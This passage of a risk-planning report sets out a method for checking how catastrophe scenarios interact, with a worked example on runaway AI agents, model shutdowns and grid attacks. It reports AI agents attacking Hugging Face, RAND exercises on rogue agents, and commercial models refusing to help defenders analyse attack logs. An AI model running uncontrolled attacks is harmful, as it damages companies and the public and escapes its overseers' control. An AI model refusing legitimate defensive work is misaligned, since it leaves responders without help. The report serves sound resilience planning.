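| Disinformation, loss of control | Loss of control → disinformation | No | No | No | Frightened people destroy useful machines |
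| Disinformation, escalation | Either | Yes | No | Yes | Leaders react to a faked attack |
| Disinformation, model failure | Neither | No | No | No | *Dropped:* an outage may slow the propagandists |
| Loss of control, escalation | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaders retaliate against the wrong country |
| Loss of control, model failure | Loss of control → model failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defenders lose a tool they need |
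| Escalation, model failure | Escalation → model failure | No | No | No | *Dropped:* the harms mostly just add up |

Eleven pairs remain. In one of them, the grid attack and the pathogen, neither event triggers the other and they share no cause, but a long outbreak leaves plenty of time for an attack to happen by chance. If serious grid attacks happened once every ten years on average, nearly one in five two-year outbreaks would include at least one.

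The table has 14 of 30 possible triggers, or nearly half, whereas the researchers in Guatemala marked about one box in nine. The scenarios here are broader than most natural hazards, and a "yes" required only a plausible route, not published evidence. People looking for connections also tend to find them. A stricter planner could require evidence from a past event, an experiment or an exercise for every "yes".

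A failed cyberattack on Poland's power grid offers some evidence for the link between a grid attack and military escalation. The government blamed Russia, and a minister said the attack had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. The attack didn't lead to war, but if it had cut off heating in midwinter, Polish leaders would have been under more pressure to retaliate.

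### A pair that survives

Loss of control could lead to a model failure because people may deliberately shut down a model to stop its agents. If agents running on a popular model begin attacking other companies, its developer or a government may shut the model down, and all its other users would lose it too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

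The reverse could happen on a small scale if a customer hurriedly moved its agents to a replacement model it hadn't tested. The two scenarios could also share a cause, such as a flaw in the model, and in both, the developer's testing is supposed to catch that flaw. But the overlap in responders matters most, because the people cleaning up after the agents may need the same model to do it.

Something close to each half of this pair happened in the summer of 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It believed the order was about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. On July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back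 online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again.

Eight days later, OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from July 9 to 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried commercial models, but that their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5 was one of the models that refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

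So defenders do rely on AI models and can suddenly be unable to use them. But in July a substitute solved the problem, and the June withdrawal had nothing to do with runaway agents. Neither event shows that a shutdown would make an attack by agents worse.

It could even make the attack less harmful, because a shutdown may stop the agents. Suppose the agents do 3 units of harm a day until defenders finish cleaning up, which takes 10 days with the model's help and 20 days without it. An 18-day outage does 1 unit a day. Separately, the two would do 30 + 18 = 48 units of harm. If both happen, and the shutdown prevents a fraction s of the agents' daily harm, then

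total = 20 × 3 × (1 − s) + 18

If the shutdown doesn't affect the agents, the total is 78. If it prevents half of their harm, the total is 48, the same as for the two events separately. If it prevents 90%, the total falls to 24.

The pair survives because a planner can't count on s being high. The agents might keep running on another copy of the model, or other attackers might use passwords the agents had stolen. In July, the agents ran on OpenAI's models while the defenders ended up using GLM-5.2, so shutting down OpenAI's models would probably have helped. A shutdown would turn out worse if the defenders and the agents relied on the same model and the agents had a copy elsewhere.

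Dependence on the model can also delay a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the authority to switch off an AI system but no workable way to manage without it. A hospital or bank might plead to keep the model running for a few more days, and the agents would also use that time.

### How to test that pair

The planner can confirm the link by finding that defenders take much longer without the model and that the agents' attack can continue after a shutdown. If most defenders could switch to a substitute within an hour, the planner should drop the pair. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and check such a substitute before an incident.

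A company could test the first point on an isolated network. A red team would play the runaway agents, following a fixed script so that every group of defenders faced the same attack. The organisers would assign groups at random to one of four conditions: normal work, the attack alone, the model outage alone, or both. They would then measure how many hours of service each group lost:

interaction = both − attack alone − outage alone + normal work

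If the attack alone causes 10 lost hours, the outage alone causes 6, both together cause 30, and normal work causes none, the interaction is 30 − 10 − 6 = 14 hours. A negative result would mean that one problem reduced the harm from the other.

Most large exercises aren't designed to measure how failures interact. GridEx, a regular exercise for North American power companies, combines many dangers. ASIS International (2024) reports that participants in the 2023 edition faced cyberattacks, gunfire at substations, a loss of remote access to their computers and false stories on social media. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). This is good practice for a severe crisis, but it can't show which combination of dangers did the damage.

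A test of defenders also wouldn't show whether officials could agree on a shutdown. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a model from a government-funded developer, to carry out cyberattacks. Officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis, and had to rely on the developer's own account of the danger. Organisers could add a third round in which ministers shut the model down and a hospital reports that it can no longer schedule operations. This would show whether anyone had planned for that, and whether ministers would reverse the decision.

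### A pair to drop

Propagandists can use AI models to write mass disinformation, but false stories don't stop a model from working, and a model failure would lead to some rumours rather than a mass campaign. It is hard to think of a likely cause for both. The responders also differ, since platforms, journalists and officials deal with disinformation, while the developer and its customers' technicians deal with an outage.

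An outage might reduce the harm from disinformation by depriving propagandists of their main tool. Suppose a campaign alone would do 20 units of harm and an outage alone 10. If the outage weakens the campaign by a quarter, the total harm is 25 units instead of 30. The benefit would probably be brief, because the propagandists could switch to another model, as users of Fable 5 could in June. But there is little reason to expect a total above 30.

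The planner should still write down why they dropped the pair. Bales notes that language models may also help people detect disinformation. If a large platform depended on one model to find fakes while propagandists used another, a failure of the platform's model would help the propagandists, and the planner should put the pair back on the list.

### Step 4: look for groups of three

Six scenarios form 20 groups of three, and in ten of them all three pairs survived. These ten are the groups without model failure, because every pair among the other five scenarios survived. The shortcut therefore saves only half the work on this list.

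The combination of a grid attack, loss of control and military escalation deserves a closer look. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises at RAND that explored a similar combination. Groups of 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it.

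The players found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly.

Combining loss of control with escalation already creates the danger of blaming the wrong country. The grid attack adds deaths, which give leaders a reason to act quickly, and damage that makes it harder to find out what happened. Investigators may need longer than leaders are willing to wait. On July 16, three days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI identified the models as its own on July 21.

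Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A planner could start with those. But the exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenario. Analysts also outnumbered current and former officials in three of the four groups.

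### Step 5: work backward from a failed response

Suppose that engineers can't restore power after a cyberattack. There could be several reasons.

They may be unable to talk to each other. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports that participants in an earlier GridEx found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". In the 2023 exercise, executives considered the system that control centres use to exchange data. The American Public Power Association reports that they thought a single failure or a shared weakness might disable it despite its layers of backups.

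They may not know which computers are safe to switch back on. The power company's security analysts would have to find out, and like Hugging Face's staff, they might depend on a commercial AI model. Step 3 dropped the pair of grid attack and model failure because step 2 covered the engineers who run the grid but not these analysts. Restoring the pair brings the number of pairs to 12 and creates an eleventh group of three: grid attack, loss of control and model failure.

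Bad weather may also keep repair crews from reaching the site. The Polish attack came during low temperatures and snowstorms, but none of the six scenarios includes the weather.

Communications would matter in other crises too. In one of the RAND exercises, players wanted a secure alternative to the telephone networks because they worried that rogue agents had compromised them. Players in all four exercises wanted a private channel to China. A communications failure could therefore disrupt the response to a grid attack, to runaway agents and to military escalation, yet it wasn't on the list. Adding it as a seventh scenario would create six more pairs to check.

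### What the check cannot do

The check doesn't supply probabilities. A "yes" means only that someone can describe a route from one scenario to another, and the surviving pairs aren't ranked by importance. Carpenter and colleagues give similar examples of AI catastrophes, including energy, biological and military ones, and note that the distribution of losses for each type is unknown. Multiplying invented numbers for two such scenarios wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of their joint probability.

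It also can't be relied on to find scenarios nobody listed. Communications and the weather came up in step 5 because exercises and a real attack had already drawn attention to them.

The check also cannot settle disagreements. The table drops the combination of the pathogen and model failure because hospitals could use another model. Nadia Kadhim of the research organisation Aithos might object. After the June withdrawal, she warned in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that the restriction could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. The check shows that the two views differ on whether a busy hospital could switch models in time. Finding out who is right requires asking hospitals or running a drill.

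### Does a check like this work?

One way to find out is to give the same list to several independent teams and see whether they keep the same pairs. Some agreement would happen by luck. If two teams each kept 11 of the 15 pairs at random, they would agree on average about

(11/15)² + (4/15)² ≈ 61%

of the time, or on about nine pairs. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

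If the teams agreed on 13 of the 15 pairs (87%), kappa would be about 0.66, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But teams can agree because they all make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

A second test is to use lists that predate a known incident. For example, researchers could take the six dangers that Chin described in August 2025 and see whether teams using the check predict that defenders might be unable to use commercial AI models during an attack by AI agents. Most specialists would find this too easy because they have since heard about the Hugging Face incident, so researchers could recruit people who haven't followed the news, or use an AI model whose training ended before July 2026. They should choose incidents by a fixed rule, such as every incident above a certain cost. They should also include incidents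 with only one cause, because otherwise a team that marked every pair as dangerous would get a perfect score.

The cleanest test would use an invented town in which the researchers had hidden links, such as two emergency services that share a fuel supplier. Half the teams would use the five steps, and the others would have the same information and time but no set method. Suppose 30% of teams without the method find a particular link, and 60% of teams with it do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group.

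That is a lot of teams, but not an absurd number. Rich Girven of RAND writes that his team ran 52 sessions in a year, each using one of nine AI crisis scenarios. If the researchers hid ten links in the town instead of one, they would learn more from each team and could probably manage with fewer teams.
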